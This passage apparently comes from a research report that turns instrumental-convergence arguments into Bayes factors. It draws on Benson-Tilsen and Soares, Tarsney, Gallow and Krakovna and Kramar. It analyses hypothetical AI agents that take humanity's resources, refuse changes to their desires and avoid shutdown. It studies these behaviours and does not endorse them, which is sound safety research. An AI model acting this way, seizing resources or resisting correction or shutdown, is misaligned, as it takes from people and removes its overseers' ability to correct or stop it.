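Benson-Tilsen and Soares give another example in which an agent spares a bit it hardly values because it can burn something it values less. Adapting this example to the one-bit universe makes burning the bit in h far more informative. If there is a third region containing a single 0, which is worth nothing as it stands, the agent can burn that 0 to set the bit in b and keep the 1 in h. Any agent that cares about h at all will do this. If the agent burns the bit in h anyway, w_h must be exactly zero, and the Bayes factor for indifference over concern is infinite.

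The spare 0 protects h only because the agent has a use for just one unit of energy. In the full Bit Universe, the agent has a reason to burn both as long as there are 0s left that it would like to turn into 1s. The example therefore doesn't support the hope that AI systems would leave Earth alone because there is so much energy elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply to that hope that an agent can take the energy in both places.

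They say that to argue an indifferent agent would ignore people, one has to show that Earth's resources aren't worth collecting, and they find that implausible. Each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, another 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in plants and other biomass, about ten days' worth of sunlight.

Taking resources from an inhabited region is strong evidence that an agent is indifferent to that region if the agent had no further use for them, for example because it already had plenty of fuel for a small job. If the agent could always use more, the evidence is weaker, because even an agent that cared mildly about the region might take from it as well as from everywhere else.

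### What leaving a region alone shows

In the original one-bit universe, an indifferent agent always burns the bit, so an agent that leaves it unburned can't be indifferent. The observer still learns little about how much the agent cares. As the table shows, the expected w_h rises from 0.5 to 0.67 however valuable the energy might have been, provided w_b can be at least as high as w_h.

MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, an essay by Yudkowsky, describes a superintelligent AI building a shell of solar collectors around the Sun. Leaving a hole to let sunlight reach Earth would reduce the AI's income by a fraction of about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. He thinks an AI would leave the hole only if it had some fondness for something that lives on Earth and needs sunlight.

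If that is right, a hole in the shell would rule out complete indifference, but it wouldn't show more than a trace of concern, because the AI gave up so little. Closing the hole would be much stronger evidence about the size of its concern. Suppose an AI that cares about Earth is equally likely to value sparing it at any fraction of the AI's income, from none to all. It would then close the hole with a probability of only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so closing it would favour indifference by a factor of about two billion. An observer who already thinks the AI is almost certainly indifferent, as Yudkowsky does by default, would learn little from seeing the hole closed.

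The rule that restraint proves concern depends on the model's assumptions, and three of them are doubtful.

The agent has to know that it can take the resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that assuming literal maximisation of utility amounts to assuming that the agent is "more or less omniscient", and that their results may have little bearing on what a particular limited algorithm would find. In the version with both weights between 0 and 1, if the agent has a 0.9 probability of discovering how to burn bits, whatever its goal, sparing the bit favours concern over indifference by a factor of 5.5 instead of an infinite one. At a probability of 0.5, the factor is 1.5. Burning still favours indifference by a factor of 2, because ignorance makes both agents less likely to burn in the same proportion. An observer who doubts the agent's ability should therefore give less weight to its restraint,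 but needn't discount evidence that it took resources. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about people who seem to have no great ambitions. Nobody has offered them the universe, so we can't infer that they don't want it.

The regions also have to be separable. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this assumption "not entirely realistic", since physics has no built-in boundaries between regions. If logging a forest floods the town below it, an agent that cares only about the town may leave the trees standing. Its restraint is then evidence that it cares about the town, but an observer who thinks the regions are independent will wrongly conclude that it cares about the forest.

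Finally, the agent must gain more by taking than by trading. Some writers had argued that cooperation is a convergent instrumental goal, so powerful AI systems would behave ethically. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that an agent with no concern for people would trade with them only while trade brought in more than force or any other means. If an indifferent agent and a friendly one would both trade peacefully when too weak to do anything else, then peaceful trade by an agent in that position has a Bayes factor of 1 between the two.

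### Resources that cost nothing

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that extra resources are never detrimental because they "can only lead to more freedom of action". Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, state the conditions this argument requires. Adding options can't lower the best expected value an agent can attain if the old options stay available, keep their values and become no harder to carry out. In practice, acquiring resources may take time, change the environment or provoke a response from others, and an agent has to account for those effects too.

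Read literally, Benson-Tilsen and Soares's definition of a "cheap lunch" excludes most of the cases the term is meant to cover, including their own example of solar panels. Panels use a lot of energy at first and return it later, but the definition requires *every* step to return all the resources borrowed. Treating construction and the later return of energy as one long step would solve this, but the agent would then have to do without the energy in the meantime. MIRI's *New paper*, the 2015 announcement of the work, does allow for such tradeoffs, describing agents as extracting resources when the usefulness of those resources outweighs the drawbacks of extracting them.

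In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow thinks that the claim that power is useful becomes trivial if it leaves out costs. Cost-free power is useful only in the sense that cost-free birthday candles are. He says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends but isn't worth the cost to him, just as a second oven might help a chef without being worth its cost.

He also rejects the reply that costs would be low for a superintelligent agent. A cost is something the agent doesn't want, so to assume that its costs are low is to assume something about its desires. This matters for anyone applying Theorem 2, because she can't check its conditions by studying the environment alone. She has to know what the agent would mind giving up, which is part of what she was trying to find out. (If she does know that the agent paid a substantial price, its choice tells her more.)

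### Who sets the weights

In 2024, Thorstad criticized the theorems as unsurprising, since we already knew that an agent that cares nothing for humanity won't treat it well. He also argued that it isn't alarming in itself for an agent to sometimes move resources between regions, because most people and governments do that and often should. In his view, we should be alarmed only if we have reason to think an agent would take enough to disempower humanity permanently.

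He argues that the Bit Universe doesn't supply one, because the weights come from outside the model. Presumably the designers choose them, and it would be a simple matter to make w_h large. The agent would then look for chances to move resources *into* the region where people live. He adds that moral philosophers have long studied how to resist bad trade-offs, and that designers could borrow their methods. For example, an agent could estimate the probability that people would judge an action not to be morally catastrophic, and ignore actions for which that probability was too low. (An agent with this rule might spare a region it had no concern for, which is another reason not to treat restraint as proof of concern.)

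Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree that designers should either give agents the right incentives towards the regions where people live or avoid building powerful maximisers. They are much less confident that giving agents the right incentives would be simple, since they expect any goal that misses part of what people value to go wrong. Thorstad replies that their theorems don't support this claim. He is right that the proofs don't cover where the weights come from, but that doesn't show that designers will find them easy to set.

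In the first row of the table, a caring agent usually values the bit in h much more than anything it could get with the energy, and burning the bit favours indifference by a factor of 20. An observer who trusts the designers might start with a 1% probability that the agent is indifferent to h, and seeing the bit burned raises that to 17%. An observer who thinks indifference is the default might start at 90% and end at 99.4%. The first observer still thinks the agent probably cares about h, but she now expects a caring agent's w_h to be about 0.03 instead of 0.5.

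## An agent paying to keep more options

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's proof that agents take resources relies on assumptions about how the universe divides into regions and how an agent adds up their value. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney assumes much less. His agent faces a decision tree that can represent any finite series of choices and chance events, and it can rank the final outcomes in any way. His model also covers agents that have to give something up or take a risk to get power. Accepting power that requires no sacrifice makes sense for most goals, but making a large sacrifice for it makes sense for far fewer, so an observer learns more about an agent's goals when it gives up a lot for power.

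Tarsney left almost all the numbers to future research. The probabilities and Bayes factors below are this report's own calculations unless credited to someone else.

### Random agents in a decision tree

A lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome. Each plan the agent could follow from a given point in the tree produces one lottery, and Tarsney identifies the agent's power at that point with the set of lotteries it can choose from. The agent's reward function gives each final outcome a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent takes the branch with the highest expected utility.

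He calls an agent "random" if the observer's prior over its utilities is symmetric and gives some probability to every region of possible utilities with nonzero volume. The prior must also give zero probability to agents that value all outcomes equally, since they effectively have no goals. A random agent also chooses at random between options that tie.

A ranking of situations is then instrumentally convergent at one of three strengths. The first two columns of the table come from Tarsney and cover a choice between two options.

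| Strength | Probability that a random agent takes the higher-ranked option | Largest possible factor for taking it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | At least 1/2 | At most 2 |
| Strict | More than 1/2 | Below 2 |
| Absolute | 1 | 1 |

These limits hold for every prior that meets the three conditions, so an observer can use them without deciding whether the utilities are uniform or even independent.

### Power that every goal can use

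Tarsney defines "more power" in several ways. The most demanding is interiority, which requires every lottery in the smaller set to lie strictly inside the larger one. So the agent with more power can start from any lottery in the smaller set and shift a little probability from any outcome that might occur to any other.

An agent that values some outcomes more than others can improve on the best lottery in the smaller set by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, and the resulting lottery is still in the larger set. Every agent with a non-trivial goal therefore strictly prefers more power in this sense, so the Bayes factor between any two such goals is exactly 1.

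On Tarsney's account, staying alive usually gives an agent more options. A living agent could presumably do nothing and get the same lottery as a dead one, and it could also choose many others. Pac-Man's escape had a factor of 1.5 because he could reach one outcome, the ghost, only by dying.

If an agent turns down power of this kind, no goal in the prior explains it, so the observer has to look outside the model. Tarsney raises the possibility that the agent is averse to seeking power, whatever its use. He suggests that an observer who knows nothing about the agent should think an aversion just as likely as an attraction. If she gives each a probability of 10%, and aversion always leads to a refusal, then seeing the agent accept free power raises the probability of an attraction by a factor of 1.11. It raises the probability that the agent has neither attitude by the same factor, so she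 still can't tell whether the agent is attracted to power for its own sake.

### Ties

Inclusion is a less demanding definition, because the larger set only has to contain everything in the smaller one and something else. For example, an agent might choose between a menu of two outcomes, A and B, and a longer menu that also includes C. If it likes C best, it has to take the longer menu. Otherwise either menu will do, so it picks one at random with equal probability.

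Seeing the agent take the longer menu therefore favours a C-lover over an A-lover by a factor of 2. A generic goal leads to the longer menu with probability 2/3, so the largest possible factor is 1.5. More generally, if the prior probability that the agent needs the extra options is r, then

q = r + (1 − r)/2 = (1 + r)/2, and therefore 1/q = 2/(1 + r)

Free information works in a similar way. Tarsney notes that learning never shrinks an agent's set of lotteries, because the agent can always ignore what it learns and act as it would have anyway. Seeing an agent look around before acting favours a goal that needs the information over one that doesn't by a factor of at most 2.

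The 2 comes entirely from assuming that the agent breaks ties by flipping a coin, and real agents may break them in other ways. The table shows how much the tie-breaking rule matters for the two menus.

| Probability that an indifferent agent takes the longer menu | Factor for a C-lover over an A-lover | Largest possible factor against a generic goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unbounded | 3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.5 |
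| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Repetition makes the tie-breaking rule matter even more. Suppose an agent faces the same two menus ten times and takes the longer one every time. If an indifferent agent would toss a new coin each time, the factor for a C-lover over an A-lover is 1,024. If it would take the longer menu 90% of the time, the factor is only 2.9. If it would toss a coin once and stick with the result out of habit, the factor stays at 2. An observer who sees a system collect permissions it never uses needs to know which of these rules the system follows when it is indifferent.

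### When the tendency vanishes

Few real choices satisfy interiority or even inclusion, because nearly every action rules something out. Tarsney therefore considers permuted inclusion, which lets us relabel the outcomes before comparing the two sets. This is close to Turner and colleagues' idea that one set of options can contain a copy of another. Under permuted inclusion, the tendency towards more power is only weakly convergent, and in one of Tarsney's examples it disappears.

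The agent can go up and accept a single lottery, or go down and choose between two.

| Option | Chance of outcome 1 | Chance of outcome 2 | Chance of outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

If we swap outcomes 1 and 2, the upper lottery becomes the first of the lower ones, so going down gives the agent more power. But the agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and down if it prefers the reverse. Each move has probability 1/2 under any symmetric prior, so the largest possible Bayes factor is 2 for either move, and the observer gains one bit whether or not the agent seeks power.

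### Choices that power can't rank

Tarsney also proves that no ranking of *all* situations can be instrumentally convergent, even weakly. His proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence. With three outcomes, it works as follows:

- With a veto, the agent rules out one outcome, and the other two each have a probability of 1/2.
- With a boost, the agent raises one outcome's probability to 3/5, and the other two each have a probability of 1/5.

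An agent that is easy to please, with utilities of 1, 1 and 0, expects 1 from the veto and 0.8 from the boost, so it prefers the veto. An agent that is hard to please, with utilities of 1, 0 and 0, expects 0.5 from the veto and 0.6 from the boost, so it prefers the boost. A symmetric prior can put nearly all its probability on either kind of agent, so we can't say which choice is more likely without knowing more about the agent.

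Once the observer has a prior, she can calculate the answer. The veto is better exactly when the utility of the middle outcome is more than a third of the way from the worst to the best. If the three utilities are independent and uniform, the probability that the veto is better is 2/3. The Bayes factor is then at most 1.5 for choosing the veto and 3 for choosing the boost.

Neither factor helps her work out which outcome the agent wants. The three outcomes are interchangeable under both options, so a goal and all its permutations lead to the same choice, and the Bayes factor between them is 1. She learns only whether the agent cares more about avoiding a bad outcome or securing a good one. Pac-Man's move at the fork, by contrast, was evidence about which outcome he liked best but not about how much he liked it.

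### Near absolute power

Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts behaviour much better when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No situation offers higher expected utility than absolute power, whatever the agent's goal. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, because expected utility changes gradually as the available lotteries change.

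Such predictable behaviour reveals very little. An agent that gives up one certain outcome to choose freely among 1,000 others faces the same choice as a Pac-Man with 1,000 kinds of fruit, so under a symmetric prior without ties the largest possible factor is 1.001. If someone offers an AI system control of almost everything and asks for nothing in return, and it accepts, we learn almost nothing about how it will use that control.

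We also can't conclude that the agent wants to take power away from anyone. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that each would accept any topping another suggested. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Power comes at other people's expense only when they want different things and won't give way.

He expects much less predictable behaviour in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for absolute power and pursuing it is risky. To seek power, an agent may also have to give up other things it wants, such as a quiet private life. Seeking power in such a world is better evidence about an agent's goals, because more goals would have led it not to.

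### What the price reveals

Suppose an agent has one outcome for certain, or can pay a price c to choose between two others. All three values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the price is in the same units. Let x be the value of the certain outcome and m the larger of the other two values. The agent pays if x is below m − c. Since m has a probability density of 2m,

Pr(pay) = ∫_c^1 (m − c) × 2m dm = 2/3 − c + c³/3

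| Price (c) | Probability of paying | Largest possible factor | Bits | Expected value of the certain outcome if the agent pays | Expected value of the better alternative if the agent pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 42.2% | 2.37 | 1.25 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 20.8% | 4.8 | 2.26 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| 0.75 | 5.7% | 17.5 | 4.13 | 0.09 | 0.92 |

The first row is the Pac-Man example again. By the last row, power-seeking is almost what Kass and Raftery would call strong evidence. The remaining goals are unusual because they give the certain outcome a value near zero and one alternative a value near the maximum. Before the choice, the observer expected these values to be 0.50 and 0.67, respectively.

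She still doesn't know which of the two alternatives the agent wants, because the Bayes factor between a goal and the same goal with the two alternatives swapped is 1 at every price. A high price shows how badly the agent wants something on the other side, but she has to wait for its next choice to find out what it wants.

The price also changes which choice is more informative. When the options are free, refusing them has a Bayes factor of up to 3, twice the maximum for taking them. Above a price of about 0.17, most agents refuse, and paying becomes the more informative choice. At a price of 0.75, refusing has a factor of at most 1.06.

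Even a tiny price can raise the largest possible factor, because it breaks ties. Suppose the agent can still have the first outcome after gaining access to the other two. If access is free, an agent that likes the first outcome best is indifferent and takes access half the time, so the largest possible factor is 1.2. If access costs a penny, that agent declines it, and the factor rises to 1.5. The other rows of the table stay the same, since no agent pays a substantial price for an outcome it already has.

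How much power the agent is buying matters as well. If it can choose among k alternatives, the probability of paying is k/(k + 1) − c + c^(k+1)/(k + 1), which gives these largest possible factors:

| Number of alternatives (k) | Free | c = 0.25 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3.56 | 8 | 32 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.37 | 4.8 | 17.5 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.52 | 2.44 | 6.14 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.35 | 2.04 | 4.16 |

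Giving up 0.75 to keep a single alternative is very informative about an agent's goals, but nearly a quarter of goals would justify giving up that much for 100 alternatives. As the number of alternatives k grows, the Bayes factor approaches 1/(1 − c), where c is the amount given up, so for large k it depends almost entirely on c.

Tarsney most wants to know how likely an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would leave it much worse off. In the simplest version, the attempt succeeds with probability s, and failure leaves the agent with an outcome worth 0. The agent tries whenever s × m exceeds x, which happens with probability s × k/(k + 1). If an agent with 100 alternatives makes an attempt with a one-in-ten chance of success, the largest possible Bayes factor is 10.1. With two alternatives, it is 15.

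### An unknown price

These figures assume that the observer knows how much the agent minds what it gives up to keep more options, which depends on the agent's goal. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to hoard resources on the way, because that would keep you waiting. If it does stop to hoard, either it doesn't mind the delay or it has some other goal.

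Suppose the observer thinks the agent's loss from paying is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The probability of paying is then 1/4, and the largest possible Bayes factor is 4. When the agent pays, her estimate of its loss falls from 0.50 to 0.27. So she should conclude partly that it wanted the options badly and partly that it didn't mind paying. Similarly, a bank robber may need money more than Thorstad does, or may just care less about other people and the law.

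### Gallow's random desires

Gallow also starts from an agent with unknown desires, a superintelligence he calls Sia, but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. Sia's desires assign a number to each "world", a complete way things could turn out. The observer expects Sia to value every world equally on average, thinks each world's value is equally likely to be above or below that average by any given amount, and treats the values of different worlds as independent. Tarsney deliberately does not assume independence.

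Gallow also prefers what he calls "grand world" decisions, in which a world includes the choice that led to it. Choosing A from a few options and choosing A from many then lead to different worlds, and Sia may prefer one to the other. If she loves calculating digits of π, for example, she may dislike spending time acquiring power.

The two menus from earlier now contain five worlds, two on the short menu and three on the long one. If their values are independent and identically distributed, Sia takes the long menu with probability 3/5, and the largest possible factor is 1.67 instead of 1.5. Ties no longer occur, but the long menu may be worse than the short one.

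His five propositions are as follows:

1. If two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour the first, and infinitely many favour the second.
2. In a grand world decision, infinitely many desires make any given act better than every alternative.
3. If Sia's desires are random, she is just as likely to prefer one act to another as the reverse.
4. If the values are also independent draws from one normal distribution, she is more likely to choose an act in a grand world decision the less it leaves to chance.
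5. In a grand world decision with n acts and random desires, each act has a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1).

By the third proposition, if Sia has only two acts, each has probability 1/2, so the Bayes factor from her choice is at most 2. Tarsney's model sets the same limit for behaviour that is even weakly convergent. The fifth proposition limits the factor to 4 for three acts and 8 for four.

If an act might lead to any of many worlds, its expected value is an average of many independent numbers, so it is rarely very high or very low. An act with one certain result is therefore more likely to be either the best option or the worst. In Gallow's illustration, three acts, ordered from most to least predictable, have probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29% of being the best. The largest possible Bayes factors are 2.6, 3.0 and 3.4, so even the most predictable act could reveal quite a lot about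 the agent's goals.

Gallow counts an act as convergent if its probability is greater than 1/n, where n is the number of possible acts. This is a much weaker requirement than being more likely than not. He compares it with asking people to pick a number between one and a billion. They pick 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but are still unlikely to pick 500,000,000. Among a hundred possible acts, one with a probability of 2% would be convergent and could have a Bayes factor of 50.

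### More choices, but not more resources

Gallow finds a bias towards acts that lead to more choices later. In one of his examples, Sia is offered a new prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. With ten prizes whose values are independent and identically distributed, she waits on the first day with probability 9/10, for a factor of 1.11. Each wait rules out one more prize as her favorite. Five waits have a combined factor of 2, and nine have a factor of 10, because only the last prize is left. An agent that keeps its options open therefore reveals little about its goal at first, but more as it turns down more options.

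He also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia can keep her desires and then choose between a and b, or accept new desires that will make her choose a. If she cares only about whether she gets a or b, she refuses the change when she prefers b and is indifferent when she prefers a. If she settles ties with a fair coin, she refuses with probability 3/4, and refusing has a factor of at most 1.33. If she also cares about the change itself, and the three possible worlds have independent, identically distributed values, she refuses with probability 2/3. Refusing then has a factor of up to 1.5, and accepting has a factor of up to 3.

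But he finds no such bias towards resources, technology or cognitive enhancement as such. He suspects that enhancement would leave more to chance, since Sia can't foresee what she'll choose once she is smarter. On his account, whether Sia acquires resources in a choice between two acts is about as predictable as a coin toss, so an observer could gain a full bit from seeing her choice, compared with nothing under interiority.

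A bias towards more choices can lead an agent to risk its life. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which she gets the same choice again if she survives. If there are at most five rounds, and she commits at the start to one of the six possible plans, all equally likely, she plays the first round with probability 5/6. The largest possible Bayes factor is therefore 1.2 if she risks her life and 6 if she chooses safety.

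Thorstad uses Gallow's argument to question whether agents that like having options would want to remove people. An agent with fewer others to interact with might have fewer decisions to make. If so, seeing a system keep its options open is not yet evidence that it is hostile.

### Does the model contain any resources?

One reader of a draft of Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* objected that none of its models includes an action like those on Bostrom's list. The draft's third proposition compares two complete plans. A plan that starts by improving technology and then makes 999,999 large changes to the world may be no more likely to beat a plan of a million small changes than to lose to it. But for almost any set of desires, the *best* plan could still start by improving technology.

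Gallow replied that he had tried to prove things about all decisions, not a particular one. He also saw two opposing biases in the reader's example. An early act that opens up more choices is favored because it belongs to more plans, but disfavored because those plans leave more to chance, and he had "no idea which of these biases will win out". The reader then suggested a version with no uncertainty and the same number of actions whether or not the agent upgrades, so that neither bias applies.

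A similar small example shows what the disagreement depends on. Sia controls a number that starts at 0. She can move it up or down by 1 at each of ten steps, or use the first step for an upgrade and then move it up or down by 10 at each of the other nine. The number can end at 11 different values without the upgrade and 10 with it.

| What the observer believes about Sia's desires | Probability of upgrading | Largest possible factor |
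|---|---|---|
| Each of the 21 worlds has its own independent, identically distributed value | 48% | 2.1 |
| She wants to finish as close as possible to a target, equally likely to be anywhere from −100 to 100 | 85.5% | 1.17 |
| She wants the number as high as possible, or as low as possible | 100% | 1 |

(In the second row, both choices sometimes bring her equally close to the target, and she tosses a coin.)

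The reader is right that an upgrade can be best for nearly every goal, but only if similar worlds have similar values, as the idle states in Dreamland might. If the value of ending at 70 is unrelated to the value of ending at 90, being able to move further is no advantage. Other readers of the draft objected that worlds with features in common should not have independent values. Gallow answered that anyone who rejects his way of spreading probability over Sia's desires should say which distribution to use instead. That is fair, and the priors in the last two rows are possible answers, but neither is symmetric, so Tarsney's theorems don't cover them.

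In a reply to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne treat how strong these arguments are as an open question. They suggest strengthening the convergence results by assuming more about the environment, for example that people constantly destroy AI systems, replace them with better models and take whatever the systems' labour produces.

In the pricing example, bad treatment lowers the value of the outcome the agent can have for certain. Suppose the observer knows that this outcome is worth at most 0.2 to the agent, with every value up to that equally likely. The probability that the agent pays 0.5 for a choice between two alternatives then rises from 20.8% to 63.7%, and the largest possible Bayes factor falls from 4.8 to 1.57. If a system pays heavily to escape bad treatment, its makers learn much less about its goals than if it had paid the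 same price to leave a comfortable position.

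## A trained agent avoiding shutdown in a new situation

Gallow challenged critics of his prior over an agent's desires to name a better one. For a trained agent, one option is to rule out every goal that would have made it behave differently in training and spread the probability over the remaining goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, study what this prior implies for an agent that faces a new situation in which it can shut itself down. They prove that, under certain assumptions, most of the remaining goals make it stay on.

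### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the trained agent's choices are optimal in the states it visited during training. The designers' reward function is in the set if the agent has learned to act optimally for it, but many others usually are too.

Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to reach a coin. If the coin is at the end of every training level, the set includes goals that reward reaching the coin and goals that reward reaching the end. In a 2022 experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent this way and then moved the coin. The agent ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

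An observer who watches only training levels gets a Bayes factor of 1 between the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end, however many levels she watches. One level with the coin moved can be enough to tell which goal the agent has. Watching the agent avoid shutdown halfway through a level wouldn't help, because it has to keep running to achieve either goal.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this situation goal-environment ambiguity, and includes a lemma that training in an ambiguous environment may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. The lemma doesn't give a probability for this outcome, so it doesn't provide a Bayes factor. Krakovna and Kramar's result provides one for the agent's choice of whether to shut down.

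### Swapping rewards that training never tested

In the shutdown setting, the agent arrives at a state it did not visit in training. One action takes it to a terminal state, where it is off. The other actions lead to other unvisited states, some of which are recurrent, meaning the agent can return to them repeatedly with certainty. The agent receives the terminal state's reward only once, whereas in the two-room environment it received the reward for Off at every step it spent there.

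Let T be the reward of the terminal state and C the reward of a recurrent state. Let V be the expected discounted number of visits to the recurrent state if the agent goes there and keeps returning. V grows without limit as the discount rate γ approaches 1, so it exceeds 1 for any agent that is patient enough.

1. Suppose shutting down is optimal. Going to the recurrent state is worth at least V × C, because no reward along the way is negative. T must therefore be at least V × C, which makes it larger than C unless both are zero.
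2. Swap the two rewards. Shutting down is now worth only C, and going to the recurrent state is worth at least V × T, which is more. The agent stays on.
3. The agent visited neither state in training, so the swap changes none of the rewards it received there. The new reward function is still in the training-compatible set.
4. Each recurrent state with V above 1 provides a different swap, because the large reward T ends up in a different place.

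With n such states, Turner and Tadepalli's counting theorem applies, as it did to Pac-Man. Ignoring ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set make the agent avoid shutdown.

The agent doesn't have to be extremely patient. If it can stay in a place once it arrives, a place ten steps away counts when γ is above about 0.83, and a place a hundred steps away counts when γ is above about 0.97.

Step 3 seems to need a condition that Krakovna and Kramar don't list. Suppose the agent could have reached one of the unvisited recurrent states from a training state. With a huge reward there, it would have gone there during training, so the swap could produce a goal that no longer fits the agent's behaviour. The argument holds if the agent had no route from its training states to the states whose rewards we swap.

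### The assumptions

Krakovna and Kramar call their assumptions simplifying and hope that later work will relax them.

- The agent learns a goal during training, which they represent as a reward function.
- Training picks that goal at random, with equal probability for every goal in the training-compatible set.
- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount rate is high.
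- The agent can't get from the new situation to any state it visited in training.

There are infinitely many reward functions, and no uniform distribution covers them all if rewards can be arbitrarily large. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, suggests limiting the size of the rewards and rounding them, which leaves finitely many reward functions.

The assumption about negative rewards can greatly change the result. Suppose the agent can go directly from the new state to any of nine places and stay there, and γ is 0.99, so staying is worth 100 times as much as a single visit. If the rewards for shutting down and for the nine places are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, shutting down is optimal only if its reward exceeds 100 times each of the others. This has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁹ (an original calculation), far below the theorem's 10% limit. If the rewards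 are instead uniform between −1 and 0, every extra step lowers the agent's total reward, and shutting down is optimal with probability 96%. The largest possible Bayes factor for staying on is essentially 1 in the first case and 23 in the second.

### Was the intended goal learned, and if not, which goal was?

The theorem treats the designers' goal as one member of a huge set, so a uniform draw would almost never select it. Most observers will give it a higher probability. Suppose an observer assigns 90% probability to the agent having learned the intended goal and 10% to it having learned a random goal from the training-compatible set. An agent with the intended goal should shut down in this situation, but it stays on by mistake 2% of the time. With nine suitable recurrent states, the theorem gives a probability of at least 90% that a random goal avoids shutdown, and we use 90%.

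The agent stays on. The Bayes factor for a random goal over the intended one is 0.9/0.02 = 45, strong evidence on Kass and Raftery's scale. The probability that the agent learned a random goal rises from 10% to

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 83%

Suppose the observer now assumes that the agent missed the intended goal, and she wants to know which goal it learned instead. Avoiding shutdown rules out one in ten of the random goals, which raises the probability of each remaining goal by a factor of only 1.11. She therefore has 5.5 bits of evidence that training went wrong, but only 0.15 bits about which goal the agent learned.

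Any goal certain to keep the agent on has a Bayes factor of 1/0.02 = 50 over the intended goal, which is the product of the two factors, 45 and 1.11. If fewer of the alternative goals led to shutdown avoidance, the observer would learn less about whether training had failed and more about how it had failed.

| Share of random goals that avoid shutdown | Factor for a random goal over the intended one | Probability of a random goal if the agent stays on | Factor for each surviving goal among the random ones |
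|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 83% | 1.11 |
| 20% | 10 | 53% | 5 |
| 2% | 1 | 10% | 50 |

Because of instrumental convergence, avoiding shutdown is therefore good evidence that an agent lacks the intended goal, but poor evidence of which goal it has instead. It is good evidence only if the intended goal would have led the agent to shut down. If the intended goal also calls for staying on 60% of the time, the Bayes factor falls from 45 to 1.5, and the probability that the agent has a random goal rises only from 10% to 14%. The next table again assumes that 90% of random goals avoid shutdown.

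| Probability that an agent with the intended goal stays on | Factor for a random goal if it stays on | Probability of a random goal if it stays on | Probability of a random goal if it shuts down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45 | 83% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 9 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 14% | 2.7% |
| 98% | 0.92 | 9.3% | 36% |

The last row might describe a heart monitor, whose designers want it to keep running. Switching itself off would be the worrying behaviour.

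Whether someone asked the agent to shut down can change which row applies. Krakovna and Kramar's setting contains no request, only an action that leads to shutdown. Thorstad compares an agent with his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting on a walk but drops it when told to. He argues that an agent that cares about human preferences may likewise prefer to keep running until someone objects. The request also gives the agent information, because the people making it may have noticed a danger that the agent hasn't. So an agent with the intended goal could stay on 60% of the time without a request but only 2% of the time with one. If agents with random goals stay on 90% of the time either way, the request raises the Bayes factor favoring random goals from 1.5 to 45.

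### The dispute over the uniform draw

When Krakovna posted the result online, Turner replied that the uniform draw was unproven and that experiments already counted against it. He had studied a neural network trained to steer a mouse through mazes where the cheese was always in a five-by-five area at the top right. The training-compatible set doesn't restrict what a goal rewards outside the training mazes, so it includes, for example, a goal that, in new mazes, rewards only reaching the bottom-left square. Most goals in the set wouldn't reliably send the mouse to the cheese or to the top right. But in new mazes, the network tended to go to the top right and to search for cheese more strongly once it was there. Turner had predicted this, on the theory that a network develops motivations related to whatever accompanied reward in training.

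We can express his objection as a Bayes factor. If the mouse's favourite square is placed uniformly at random in a 25-by-25 maze, it has a 4% chance of being in a particular five-by-five corner. If the mouse has a 90% chance of heading for that corner under a rival theory, seeing it do so favours the rival by a factor of 22.5. A few such results would leave very little support for the uniform draw.

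Krakovna agreed that the assumption was strong, and that the training-compatible set can't generally predict how a network will behave in new situations. She claimed only that the set can still predict power-seeking. Both theories about the mouse do seem to predict that it will avoid shutdown, since it has to stay on whether it wants to reach the cheese, the top right or the bottom left. Turner accepted the distinction but replied that a conclusion is less probable if it depends on an improbable assumption. He still expected capable agents to seek power, for other reasons.

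Turner thought the result didn't apply to large language models. Krakovna answered that it concerned standard reinforcement learning and was never meant for language models, though some version might hold for fine-tuned ones. Turner asked which formal assumption excluded them. Someone pointed out that developers penalise a language model for drifting too far from its original behaviour during fine-tuning, and the theorem has no such penalty. Turner agreed that this would exclude them.

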